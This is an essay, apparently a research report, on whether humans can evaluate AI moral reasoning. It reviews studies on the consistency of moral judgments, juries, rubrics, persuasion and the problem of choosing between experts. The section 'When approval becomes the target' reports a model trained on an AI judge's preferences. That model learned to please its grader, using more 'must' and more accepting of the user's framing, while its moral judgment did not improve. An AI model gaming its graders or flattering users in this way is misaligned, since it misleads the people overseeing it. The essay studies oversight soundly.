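People's judgments about who should get a kidney also change when they are asked again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies included 52 people who had answered enough questions. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy choices, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six.

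We can use these figures to estimate how often asking twice would produce a conflict. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, she will contradict herself about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Some people are much more consistent than others, which brings the average down to about 20%. So the authority would lose roughly one verdict in five on close calls, and almost none on easy ones.

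Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of children. Depending on the case, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

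When someone changes her mind, the authority still has to decide which answer to use. About half of the participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people might have worked out what mattered to them or might have been getting tired, and that we can't tell which from their choices alone. Repetition alone can also change a verdict, since people tend to condemn a wrongdoing less after reading about it several times.

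Asking people again costs little in wages. The participants earned $12 an hour, and at the speeds Boerstler and colleagues recorded, a session of 60 choices takes less than ten minutes, so it would cost under $2 per person. Getting them to return is harder. Of the 1,410 people who began the larger study, only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions, and 132 completed all five. Members of an ethics panel would be more likely to return, but the authority would still have to wait weeks for an answer.

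### More time to think

Giving people more time to think might correct hasty intuitions. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that deliberate thinking makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while quick emotional reactions make them less willing. Many experiments have tested this by limiting people's time, distracting them with another task, tiring them out first, or encouraging them to rely on intuition or reasoning.

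In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) combined 68 results from these experiments, with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but not statistically significant. It was also not significant when Rehren looked only at dilemmas like the push, which supposedly create the strongest conflict between emotion and calculation.

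The average effect could be near zero because people changed their verdicts in opposite directions. Even a large effect would show only that thinking time changes verdicts, not that it improves them. If slower evaluators approved more sacrifices, a utilitarian would call that progress, but someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect might call it a loss of moral sense.

Nothing in the kidney choices suggests that people waver because they rush. In the controversial cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer than when they gave it, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in one case. Most likely, people are both slower and less consistent when they find a choice difficult. Telling philosophers to reflect didn't reduce order effects either.

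An extra hour may still help the evaluator a great deal if she uses it to find a missing premise or check a survival statistic. The experiments concern only whether spending longer on the same few sentences improves someone's verdict on them.

### Eleven evaluators instead of one

The best case for using many evaluators comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that 11 people each judge whether a rule is acceptable, that one answer is right, and that each person has the same chance *p* of giving it, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six of them are. To find the chance of this, we add up the chances that exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 are right. The chance that exactly *k* are right is

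C(11, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 11. If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. This is a large improvement, and no individual has to become any wiser.

By the same arithmetic, asking more people can make the majority less reliable if everyone reads the same misleading summary. Suppose its wording lowers each person's chance of being right to 45%. The majority is then right only about 37% of the time, so the authority would do better to ask one person. With 101 people, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

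Averaging scores has the same limitation. If individual ratings typically vary by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the average of 11 ratings varies by only about 0.45. But if the summary raises everyone's rating by half a point, the average rises by half a point no matter how many people the authority asks.

The authority can do better by giving different people different versions. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time under one wording and 45% under the other, and about half of the 11 read each. The majority is then right about 70% of the time. That is lower than the 92% it would reach if everyone read the better wording, but far higher than the 37% that would result if an AI system chose the worse wording for everyone. The authority could also compare the two groups' answers to see whether the wording matters, although with five or six people in each group it would notice only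 a large effect.

This protects the authority against the effects of wording that it thought to vary, but not against a prejudice that all 11 people already had, such as a dislike of patients who drink. If most people are wrong about a moral question, asking more of them makes it more likely that the majority will be wrong.

### Letting evaluators argue

Other people may notice mistakes that an evaluator misses in her own judgments. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, ran two experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, people were more likely to recognize an inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. This fits the earlier finding that people judge an argument more strictly when they think a stranger wrote it.

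Explaining a verdict can change it even when nobody objects. In the interviews about kidney allocation reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds, as they reasoned, about whether some fact about the patients mattered. For two, the fact was whether a patient had dependents. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of their quality of life. These changes at least came with reasons that a colleague could examine, unlike a choice that just changes from one day to another.

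There is little evidence that argument improves moral verdicts, apart from the nine-year-olds who discussed the broken cups. The authority would do best to use discussion to find contradictions and missing considerations, and to be more cautious about treating final agreement as evidence that the group is right.

Discussion also undermines the benefit of asking many people. If one confident member persuades the other ten, the authority gets 11 verdicts that reflect one person's opinion. To preserve the independent verdicts, it can record everyone's answer before they meet, then ask again afterwards and require a reason for each change. Everyone then has to answer twice as well as attend the meeting.

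### Adding up the hours

We can now compare the cost of checking the ten-page kidney argument carefully with the cost of deliberating without it. The figures below are assumptions, not measurements:

- Each reading of the argument takes an hour.
- An independent writer needs five hours to prepare two wordings in two orders and check that all four versions state the same facts.
- A discussion lasts two hours.
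- To produce its own rule, an eight-member panel would spend ten hours per member on reading and meetings, and its staff would spend 20 hours on drafting.

| Procedure | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| One evaluator reads one version | 1 |
| Eleven evaluators each read one of the four versions | 16 |
| Eleven evaluators each read all four versions | 49 |
| They read all four again a week later | 93 |
| They also meet to discuss the argument | 115 |
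| The panel deliberates and writes its own rule | 100 |

On these figures, the most careful check takes longer than deliberating. The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If later readings took 20 minutes instead of an hour, having everyone read all four versions once would take 27 hours instead of 49. But people who skim a familiar argument may repeat their first verdict, which would defeat the purpose of asking again. If the panel needed 500 hours to write its own rule, every check in the table would take far less time than that.

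The authority might also have to check more than one argument. If it used the 49-hour check, rejected two arguments and accepted a third, it would spend 147 hours checking. It might still learn something from the rejected arguments, but it would also learn something by deliberating.

Testing only the verdicts on which the argument depends could save a lot of time. Suppose one evaluator spends an hour finding five such verdicts, and the independent writer again spends five hours preparing four versions of each. People whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect took 98 seconds a case. At that rate, each evaluator would need about 33 minutes to judge all 20 versions, and 11 evaluators would need about six hours in total. The whole check would take about 12 hours, roughly an eighth of the time the panel would need to deliberate.

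This design takes little time because it assumes that someone can find the right five verdicts in an hour. If the evaluator overlooks the premise that a year of life counts the same no matter who lives it, 11 people will carefully test the rest of the argument but not its main weakness.

The authority also has to decide what to do with arguments that the check doesn't settle. If it sends them to the full panel, each one takes 100 hours on top of the 12 for the check. The average is then 32 hours per argument if the check fails one time in five, and 59 hours if it fails 47% of the time. Verdicts are least consistent on close calls, so the authority will save the least time on the questions where it most needs help.

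## How well do people judge moral reasoning written by AI?

When researchers ask people to judge moral reasoning written by AI, they usually have each person read one version of a text and score it, much like the simplest of the transplant authority's checks. These scores are the most direct evidence we have about whether people can check an AI system's ethics, but they depend partly on things that have little to do with the reasoning.

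### A newspaper ethicist and a chatbot

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in a *New York Times* column called The Ethicist. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write advice on 50 dilemmas from the column, then asked 900 Americans to rate the advice. On average, people found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

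GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is weak by current standards, so readers would probably like a current model's advice even more. But the raters judged correctness by their own standard, so their scores show only how correct the advice seemed to them. Suppose a woman asks whether she may read her late mother's diaries. One reply warmly tells her to do what feels right, and another says that her mother's wish for privacy still counts. Readers may prefer the first because it is kinder to her. If the expert has noticed something that most readers miss, his advice may even score lower because of it.

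In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants guessed who had written each one and said how much they agreed with it. Their guesses were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

Participants had no overall preference for human justifications, and they favoured the models' in particularly difficult dilemmas. This could be good news, because those are the cases where people would most want help. It could also mean that people have weaker verdicts on hard cases, so they resist a well-written justification less. We can't tell from agreement alone which explanation is right.

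Garcia and colleagues also found that people agreed less with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Because people often guess the author wrong, they mark down some human writing and fail to mark down some AI writing. Suppose readers identify the author correctly 70% of the time and take one point off anything they attribute to AI. AI texts lose 0.7 points on average and human texts lose 0.3. If a developer trains the model to write so much like a person that readers can only guess, both lose 0.5, so the model's average score rises by 0.2 points even though its moral reasoning hasn't changed.

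### Cues that cost nothing to change

In the same experiments, the length of a justification, its typos, and its use of "I" and of words such as "save" and "lives" influenced people's guesses about the author and how much they agreed with it. People tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning. Garcia and colleagues suggest this may be because people expect AI to favour it.

A reader can learn something about the reasoning from some of these features. A longer answer may deal with more objections, and talk of lives saved may reveal a principle that the reader has good reason to reject. But an AI system can change any of these features without changing its argument. It could describe the years rule as giving patients "time with their families" instead of "the most years of life". The evaluator on the ethics panel might then like the rule better, though each kidney would still go to the same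 patient as before. She could also reject a good rule because its defence is dry and numerical.

Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that when writing well was hard, reviewers of academic papers could treat a polished manuscript as evidence of months of effort. Now anyone can generate competent prose on demand, so the amount and quality of the writing no longer help reviewers tell good papers from bad ones. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing.

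This is easier in a field where the reviewer can look at data or run code instead. In moral philosophy, an argument without its prose is little more than premises and the steps between them. An evaluator could still ask for those in a plain list, as Pensatura's records provide, and that would remove much of the decorative language. But someone would have to word the premises, and their wording can sway her too.

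Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the prejudice about authorship. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) describes an experiment in which Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a literary style. They sometimes labelled the AI's text as human and the human's as AI. Both the people and the models rated the same text differently depending on its label. The test concerned style, where opinions may be especially easy to sway, but readers can also easily find what they expect in a moral argument.

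It is sometimes reasonable to care who wrote a text. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that if an expert human wrote a text, that is evidence its view is worth thinking about, even if an AI system could have produced the same words. This is a sensible way for a busy reader to decide what to read, but it doesn't help the evaluator, who already knows that an AI system wrote all ten pages and has to tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

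### Philosophers marking anonymous answers

We might expect philosophers to be harder to impress. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025, though a few dropped out. Each year the group submitted questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one of the questions, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The group then marked the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities they had chosen themselves.

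| Year | Model | Average score for the model | Average score for the philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). It scored 4.4 against 3.9 for rigour and 4.1 against 3.7 for philosophical depth. Yet in interviews the participants said that AI lacked depth and originality, and by 2025 they objected more firmly than before that it couldn't really think philosophically.

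A later version of the study calls this "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that people's beliefs about AI stayed the same while their own blind ratings of it rose. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, raises the possibility that the philosophers were defensively changing the standard AI had to meet. The researchers suggest, more kindly, that AI had made the philosophers think harder about what is distinctively human in philosophy. Weinberg suspects both explanations are partly true.

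Another possibility is that participants had learned things from using AI that a blind test couldn't reveal. One had tried to show that an AI system's argument about free will led to absurdity. He said the system either returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. In the blind test, nobody could ask the author follow-up questions, and an answer can look rigorous until someone challenges it. Current models probably handle objections better than that one did. Still, the evaluator might learn more by spending half her hour arguing with the AI system than by reading its ten pages twice.

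The study is too small to support strong conclusions about philosophers. Only two of the 16 participants gave ethics as their field, and several were undergraduates or master's students marking the work of professors. The professors may not have put much effort into a single anonymous answer. Even so, the group wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and tried to pick questions that would expose the AI. Unless the model's answers really were deeper than the professors', these people probably could not reliably recognize shallow philosophy in written answers.

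The originality scores are also doubtful because a reader who sees one answer can't tell whether the same system gives everyone the same idea. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each response in a large set went beyond the ideas that kept recurring, and compared this with the creativity scores that an automatic rater gave each response by itself.

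Among college admissions essays written by people, an essay that was one standard deviation further from the common ideas scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher for creativity. Among essays written by AI, the difference was only 0.05 standard deviations. Moon and colleagues argue that a model can vary its wording enough to earn a high creativity score while repeating a narrow set of ideas. If 50 transplant authorities consulted the same AI system, each evaluator might consider the proposal original, even though all 50 proposals were essentially the same.

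### Referees and prize judges

Some AI-assisted philosophy has already passed expert review. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), a guest post on Daily Nous, Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on which detection software he uses and how many false alarms he allows. Assistance may mean anything from polishing a paragraph to writing the paper, so we can't conclude that referees approved AI reasoning in 12% of articles.

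Referees will also have less time for each paper if submissions keep growing. In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, Justin Weinberg (2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that some referees' reports are AI-written. He also notes that philosophers have begun trying to test and measure what AI systems can do in their field.

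One of those efforts is an essay contest run by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. According to their announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, each entrant could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, and entrants had to explain how they produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, and the organizers expect to announce the results at the end of January.

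These judges are much more expert than most of the people who marked anonymous answers in Meng's study, and an essay gives them more to assess than a short reply does. But they will know that every essay is mostly AI's work, and they will have no human essays to compare them with. The contest can therefore identify the best AI essays, but it can't show whether philosophers would rank them above their colleagues' papers. It also won't reveal a subtle mistake in an essay that two judges admire.

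*AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on Brian Leiter's philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, praises the judges but notes that they lean towards fairly technical areas, where AI might be expected to do better. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, also expects the most progress in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where results can be verified. He finds AI prose "often atrocious" and says that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He is still optimistic because AI systems can turn published theories into formal statements and search for counterexamples on a scale that people can't match.

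Strohmaier's proposal would make better use of an evaluator than asking her to grade essays. If the AI system finds a case where its own rule for allocating kidneys passes over a former donor, she can judge that case in a minute, and it hardly matters whether she likes the system's prose. She would still have to rely on the system to search honestly and to show her cases against its recommendation as well as cases for it.

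### Marking with a philosopher's checklist

A checklist, or rubric, should make evaluators rely less on their overall impression of a text, because they check whether it mentions a particular consideration or avoids a particular mistake. MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with checklists written by professional philosophers. Half of the dilemmas are public, and each of those has between 10 and 30 criteria, weighted by importance. One model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. Leading models scored about 60% to 75%.

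In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected the test was unfair, because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote analyses. No single analysis is likely to mention every relevant point. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, then checked how much of each philosopher's list the model's list contained.

| Model | Score for the model's written analysis | Share of the philosophers' checklist covered by the model's checklist |
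|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The last two are small models that were years behind the leading ones. They wrote much worse analyses, but their checklists covered almost as much of the philosophers' lists as the other models' did. LLaMA 3.1 8B's covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This looks like a generator–verifier gap in ethics, since a weak model could list what a good analysis should contain without being able to write one. If people are similar, an evaluator could write a decent marking scheme for a system that reasons much better than she does.

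The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Some of the difference comes from the format, because a list can include a point in six words, whereas an analysis has to fit its points together. The measure also doesn't penalize a model for adding irrelevant items. And finding the considerations is only the first part of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a checklist shows what a model knows, but that organizing those considerations into a sound analysis takes a separate ability. The evaluator could list years of life, time on the waiting list and past donation without being able to weigh them.

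The models' checklists also contained points that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's, or about five per list for the models and two for the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar had chosen dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points that the models' lists lacked, so the models' advantage may be larger on other dilemmas.

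The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help decide which points were unique, and GPT-5.4's own lists had the highest ratio, with 4.4 unique points for every one of the philosophers'. The other models' ratios ranged from 1.6 to 2.9. GPT-5.4 may have written the fullest lists, but it may also have been better at noticing distinctions it had drawn itself. Such a bias wouldn't overturn the result, because every other model was also ahead of the philosophers.

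This matters because a checklist gives credit only for points its author thought of. Suppose a philosopher writes 20 criteria for the kidney dilemma and forgets about former donors. An analysis that points out the unfairness to them gets no credit for it, while one that covers the 20 criteria gets full marks. The checklist would then favour conventional answers over better ones, which is a flaw in a check on reasoning that people couldn't have produced.

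Adding the models' points to the philosophers' lists would help, but somebody has to decide which additions deserve credit. An answer surely deserves credit for noting that the rule may send more kidneys to richer districts, but not for noting that it may disappoint patients whose names come late in the alphabet, unless the rule uses names. If a consideration were truly unfamiliar, the evaluator would have to judge whether it matters, which is the kind of judgment the checklist was meant to avoid.

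The wording of the criteria also affects the scores. When a philosopher and a model wrote criteria making the same moral point, the same analysis was less likely to satisfy the philosopher's. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general. For example, an analysis that discusses waiting time thoroughly could still fail a criterion that requires it to mention the 67-year-old's six-year wait.

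Rewriting the checklists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the original checklists underrated the models' moral reasoning. They are probably right, since a good analysis shouldn't fail over a detail. But general criteria are easier for any analysis to meet, including a poor one, so the new checklists should reject fewer good analyses but may accept more bad ones. To find out, someone would have to use both versions to score analyses known to be bad.

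### When approval becomes the target

So far, the AI systems have not been trained on grades from the people or checklists used to judge their moral reasoning. Under Bentham's Bulldog's plan, the next systems would be trained on philosophers' grades, so they would also learn to produce any irrelevant feature that graders happened to like.

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test with a model as the grader. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that each contained two incompatible duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, then argued each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.

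In training, the model wrote eight arguments in response to the same prompt, then judged every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 56 comparisons. If it chose differently when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers then adjusted the model to write more like the winning arguments, with a penalty for length so that it couldn't win by writing longer arguments.

The judge's ratings resembled people's. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When it preferred the same argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where people had a strong preference. But it had no consistent preference in about a third of the pairs. A larger model from the same family, which the researchers didn't use for training, agreed with trained human raters about as well as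 the raters agreed with one another.

They then tested the trained model on moral questions from outside the tournament.

| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever side was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
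| Chose the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and less sensitive to order, so it would have done better on the transplant authority's consistency test. But its moral judgment didn't improve, and it was more likely to accept the user's assumptions. If a panel member asked how to tell older patients about the years rule, such a model would be a little more likely to draft a kind letter without asking whether the rule was fair.

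The drop of three points on the fables is small, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The fables were the only one of these tests with a clear right answer, so they are the best evidence here about accuracy. The increase in accepting the user's framing is less precise, because the model being tested also did the scoring. The increase was 2.3 points by that model's scoring, but 4.3 points when the larger model scored the same answers.

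The model's style changed much more than its judgment. The model used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. It also wrote shorter sentences and used more bullet points and bold type. The judge rewarded "must" and similar words more than any other feature the researchers tracked. An evaluator would have found the new arguments harder to check, since "because" often introduces the premise she needs to examine.

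Training also made the model a less consistent judge of arguments, even as it became more confident in its moral verdicts. The share of human-rated pairs on which it had no consistent preference rose from 33.5% to 47%. A developer who used each generation of AI systems to grade the next might not notice this, because when the model did have a consistent preference, it matched the human ratings as often as before.

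The researchers made verdicts even steadier, without any training, by putting four carefully chosen examples in the original model's instructions. When the order changed, the model's verdict changed only 2.1% of the time. It also sided with the narrator much less often (26.8%). Anyone who tested only for consistency would have chosen this version, even though it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, up from 5.2%.

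Gemma-4 4B is a very small model, and a better judge might have rewarded better things. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that newer and larger models are generally better at judging philosophical arguments. A philosopher would also notice some tricks that a small model misses. But training against better judges would more strongly favor subtler ways of pleasing them. Philosophers also don't have time to read 56 comparisons for every prompt, so a developer would probably train a model to imitate their grades and use it as the judge.

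More capable systems are also more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

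## Can an evaluator recognize a better moral reasoner without an answer key?

An AI system that persuades better than people do might also reason about ethics better, or it might only sound as if it does. Suppose the transplant authority consults two systems, North and South. North defends the years rule. South recommends giving each kidney to the patient who has waited longest, with former donors at the front of the queue. The evaluator has a firm view about former donors but no view on many of the authority's other questions, so she would like to know which system to trust. Which one she should trust depends on what would make a moral answer correct.

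### Three standards of correctness

Philosophers disagree about what makes moral answers correct, and each standard implies a different way for an intuition to go wrong.

| Standard | Her verdict that the former donor comes first is wrong if | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts independent of us | a past gift gives nobody a stronger claim, whatever anyone thinks | No observation, only other moral judgments |
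| What she would endorse on reflection | she would drop it after considering all the relevant facts and arguments | More reflection, as far as she can afford it |
| Her present values | it doesn't fit what she cares about now, perhaps because she misread the case | Reading the case again, or answering on another day |

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defines moral realism partly as the view that some moral claims are true independently of minds and language. If realists are right, everyone could share a mistaken intuition and keep it no matter how long they thought about it.

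If the standard is what an evaluator would endorse on reflection, her verdict is a kind of forecast of where her thinking would end up. She can test a short-range forecast by reading an argument she had missed and seeing whether she changes her mind. But nobody can run the whole process of reflection, and wording and order can affect where it ends. Ruth and Omar both reflected carefully and ended up with different views about population. So Bentham's Bulldog seems too optimistic in suggesting that we can check what we would care about in other circumstances, and that AI systems should therefore find moral truth easier to discover if it consists of such facts.

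The evaluator's present values are the easiest standard to apply. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that social scientists already know how to measure preferences and that machine-learning engineers can extract them from data. They add that this doesn't make preferences the right target, since some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor.

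This standard also leaves a better moral reasoner little to do beyond correcting the evaluator's facts or showing her that two of her values conflict. If she understands the case and knows what she cares about, a system that still disagrees with her is wrong by definition. Supervising a system with better moral judgment than ours makes the most sense under the other two standards, but it is much harder to check answers against them.

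### Could evolution have misled us?

The evolutionary debunking argument challenges anyone who uses intuitions to detect moral facts independent of us. Dale and Saad explain it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but he has lost his reason for holding it.

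According to the argument, natural selection is like the pill. People who loved their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, whether or not morality required them to do so. If selection would have given us the same feelings whatever the moral facts were, our feelings are no evidence about those facts. The evaluator's sympathy for the former donor might be an example, because liking generous people would have helped our ancestors leave more descendants whether or not generosity is morally good.

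We can put the point in terms of probability. How much a verdict should change our confidence depends on this ratio:

*chance of having the verdict if it is right* ÷ *chance of having it if it is wrong*

A ratio of 5 would make the verdict good evidence. The debunker claims that the ratio is 1, so the verdict should change nothing.

The philosopher Sharon Street used the argument to support the view that moral facts depend on our attitudes. On her view, evolution helped create the moral facts by shaping those attitudes, so it would be no coincidence if our intuitions fitted them. Similarly, people don't worry that their upbringing has misled them about the rules of etiquette, because people's attitudes determine what those rules are. The argument therefore gives us much less reason to distrust our intuitions if the standard is what we would endorse on reflection.

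A common reply is that the argument would also count against our knowledge of infinite sets, or our knowledge that stars still exist after they have moved beyond the visible universe (an example from Bentham's Bulldog), since evolution didn't select people for knowing these things either. Evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we have used to learn many things that never helped anyone reproduce, and ethics could be one of them.

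The reply seems right about our ability to reason but weaker about the judgments we start from. We believe in the distant stars because their existence follows from tested physics, but the evaluator's belief that a gift earns a place in the queue doesn't follow from anything tested. If that belief is one of her starting points, good reasoning will only draw further conclusions from it. The most reasonable response is probably to trust an intuition less when it would obviously have helped our ancestors, as with the feeling that our own group matters more. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue along these lines that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not concern for everyone's good.

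Consulting an AI system doesn't avoid the problem. North and South learned their intuitions from human writing, so whatever distorted the writers' judgment probably distorted those intuitions too. A developer could tell a system to follow whichever moral theory is true, but as Dale and Saad note, choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgment, and a sweeping debunking argument would apply to it as well.

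### Choosing between two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Ethicists call this difficulty the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need another expert's advice, and the people who do need it don't know enough to tell whether it is right.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. Most of these are more useful for judging doctors than for judging moral reasoners.

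| Evidence | Choosing a doctor | Choosing between North and South |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One doctor answers objections that the other can't | The evaluator can notice the same thing, but skill at debating may explain it |
| Agreement | Most specialists recommend the same treatment | Philosophers remain divided over the main moral theories |
| Credentials | Examiners who knew medicine passed her | Examiners can confirm that a system knows the arguments, but not that it draws the right conclusions |
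| Interests | The novice can find out who pays her | The evaluator can ask who trained the system and what they rewarded |
| Track record | Her patients recover | Nobody has an agreed record of correct moral answers |

A novice who can't tell whether an expert's rebuttals are true may still see that one expert answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give them too. AI systems reply to everything within seconds, so quick, smooth replies are nearly useless for choosing between them.

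Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. If North's developer trained it on the approval of hospital administrators, the evaluator has a similar reason to be suspicious of it. But if neither system has an obvious bias, she still doesn't know which one is right.

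The best evidence may be a track record. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can judge the claim today, but on that date anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. A novice who sees several such predictions come true can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the forecaster knows something about eclipses.

No later outcome settles a moral claim. If the authority adopts the years rule, it will learn how many years of life patients gained and how many people died waiting, but it won't learn from those figures whether the exchange was fair. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, pointed out this lack of feedback in January 2026.

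A developer could test a system's moral reasoning by training it only on texts written before 1700 and seeing whether it condemned slavery. This would be a good test, and a system that passed would deserve some extra trust. But we would be marking its answers by our own moral beliefs. That works for slavery, where we are surely right, but not for questions where we may be mistaken.

Sometimes people can also see the results of moral advice. If couples who follow a counsellor's advice stop fighting and grow closer, she probably understands something about how they should treat each other. Judging advice by its results works when good advice makes life better for everyone involved. But a rule for allocating donor kidneys helps some patients at the expense of others, and doing the right thing often leaves a person worse off.

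The evaluator can still find out which system is better informed. Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers to a field's main questions from knowing the evidence and arguments about them. The evaluator could ask North and South for the strongest objections to their own rules, then compare their lists with one written by a philosopher. Knowing the arguments probably helps a system find the right answer, but two systems could know all of them and still disagree.

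Philosophers don't agree on what an evaluator should look for without an answer key. Most of the 4,087 philosophers who took part in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* thought that philosophical training helps people acquire moral expertise, but they disagreed about what moral expertise is.

### Letting each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog's plan for each generation of AI systems to grade the next is a way to find better moral reasoners without a track record. Human philosophers would grade the first systems until developers had some that were better than most philosophers, and those would take over the grading. The plan works only if four things are true:

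1. Graders can recognize moral reasoning that is better than their own.
2. This holds for every generation of graders, not just the human one.
3. Mistakes made in early rounds don't accumulate in later ones.
4. Graders can score competence separately from agreement with their own views.

Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

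One reader on Forethought's site replied that it isn't at all obvious that people recognize good philosophy better than they produce it. Wei Dai has the same doubt in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. People can spot a badly drawn hand, but they also understand how hands work and can photograph as many as they need. They have no comparable understanding of what makes philosophy good, and no quick way to produce more of it.

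Recognizing Parfit's talent also involves an easy comparison. A casual chess player can tell that a grandmaster is much better than she is, but she can't tell which of two grandmasters is stronger by watching them think. She can find out by having them play each other. Graders in this plan have to compare systems that may all be better than they are, and ethics has no equivalent of a game result to show which system is better.

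A philosopher's approval is also weaker evidence of quality than it may appear. In July 2026, in a passage reprinted on Daily Nous, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that a text carries more weight if an expert wrote it than if she only approved what an AI system had written. A reader easily accepts an approximate word, whereas a writer has to search for the right one. Experts may also choose words for reasons they aren't aware of, so they can't check whether a finished text reflects those reasons.

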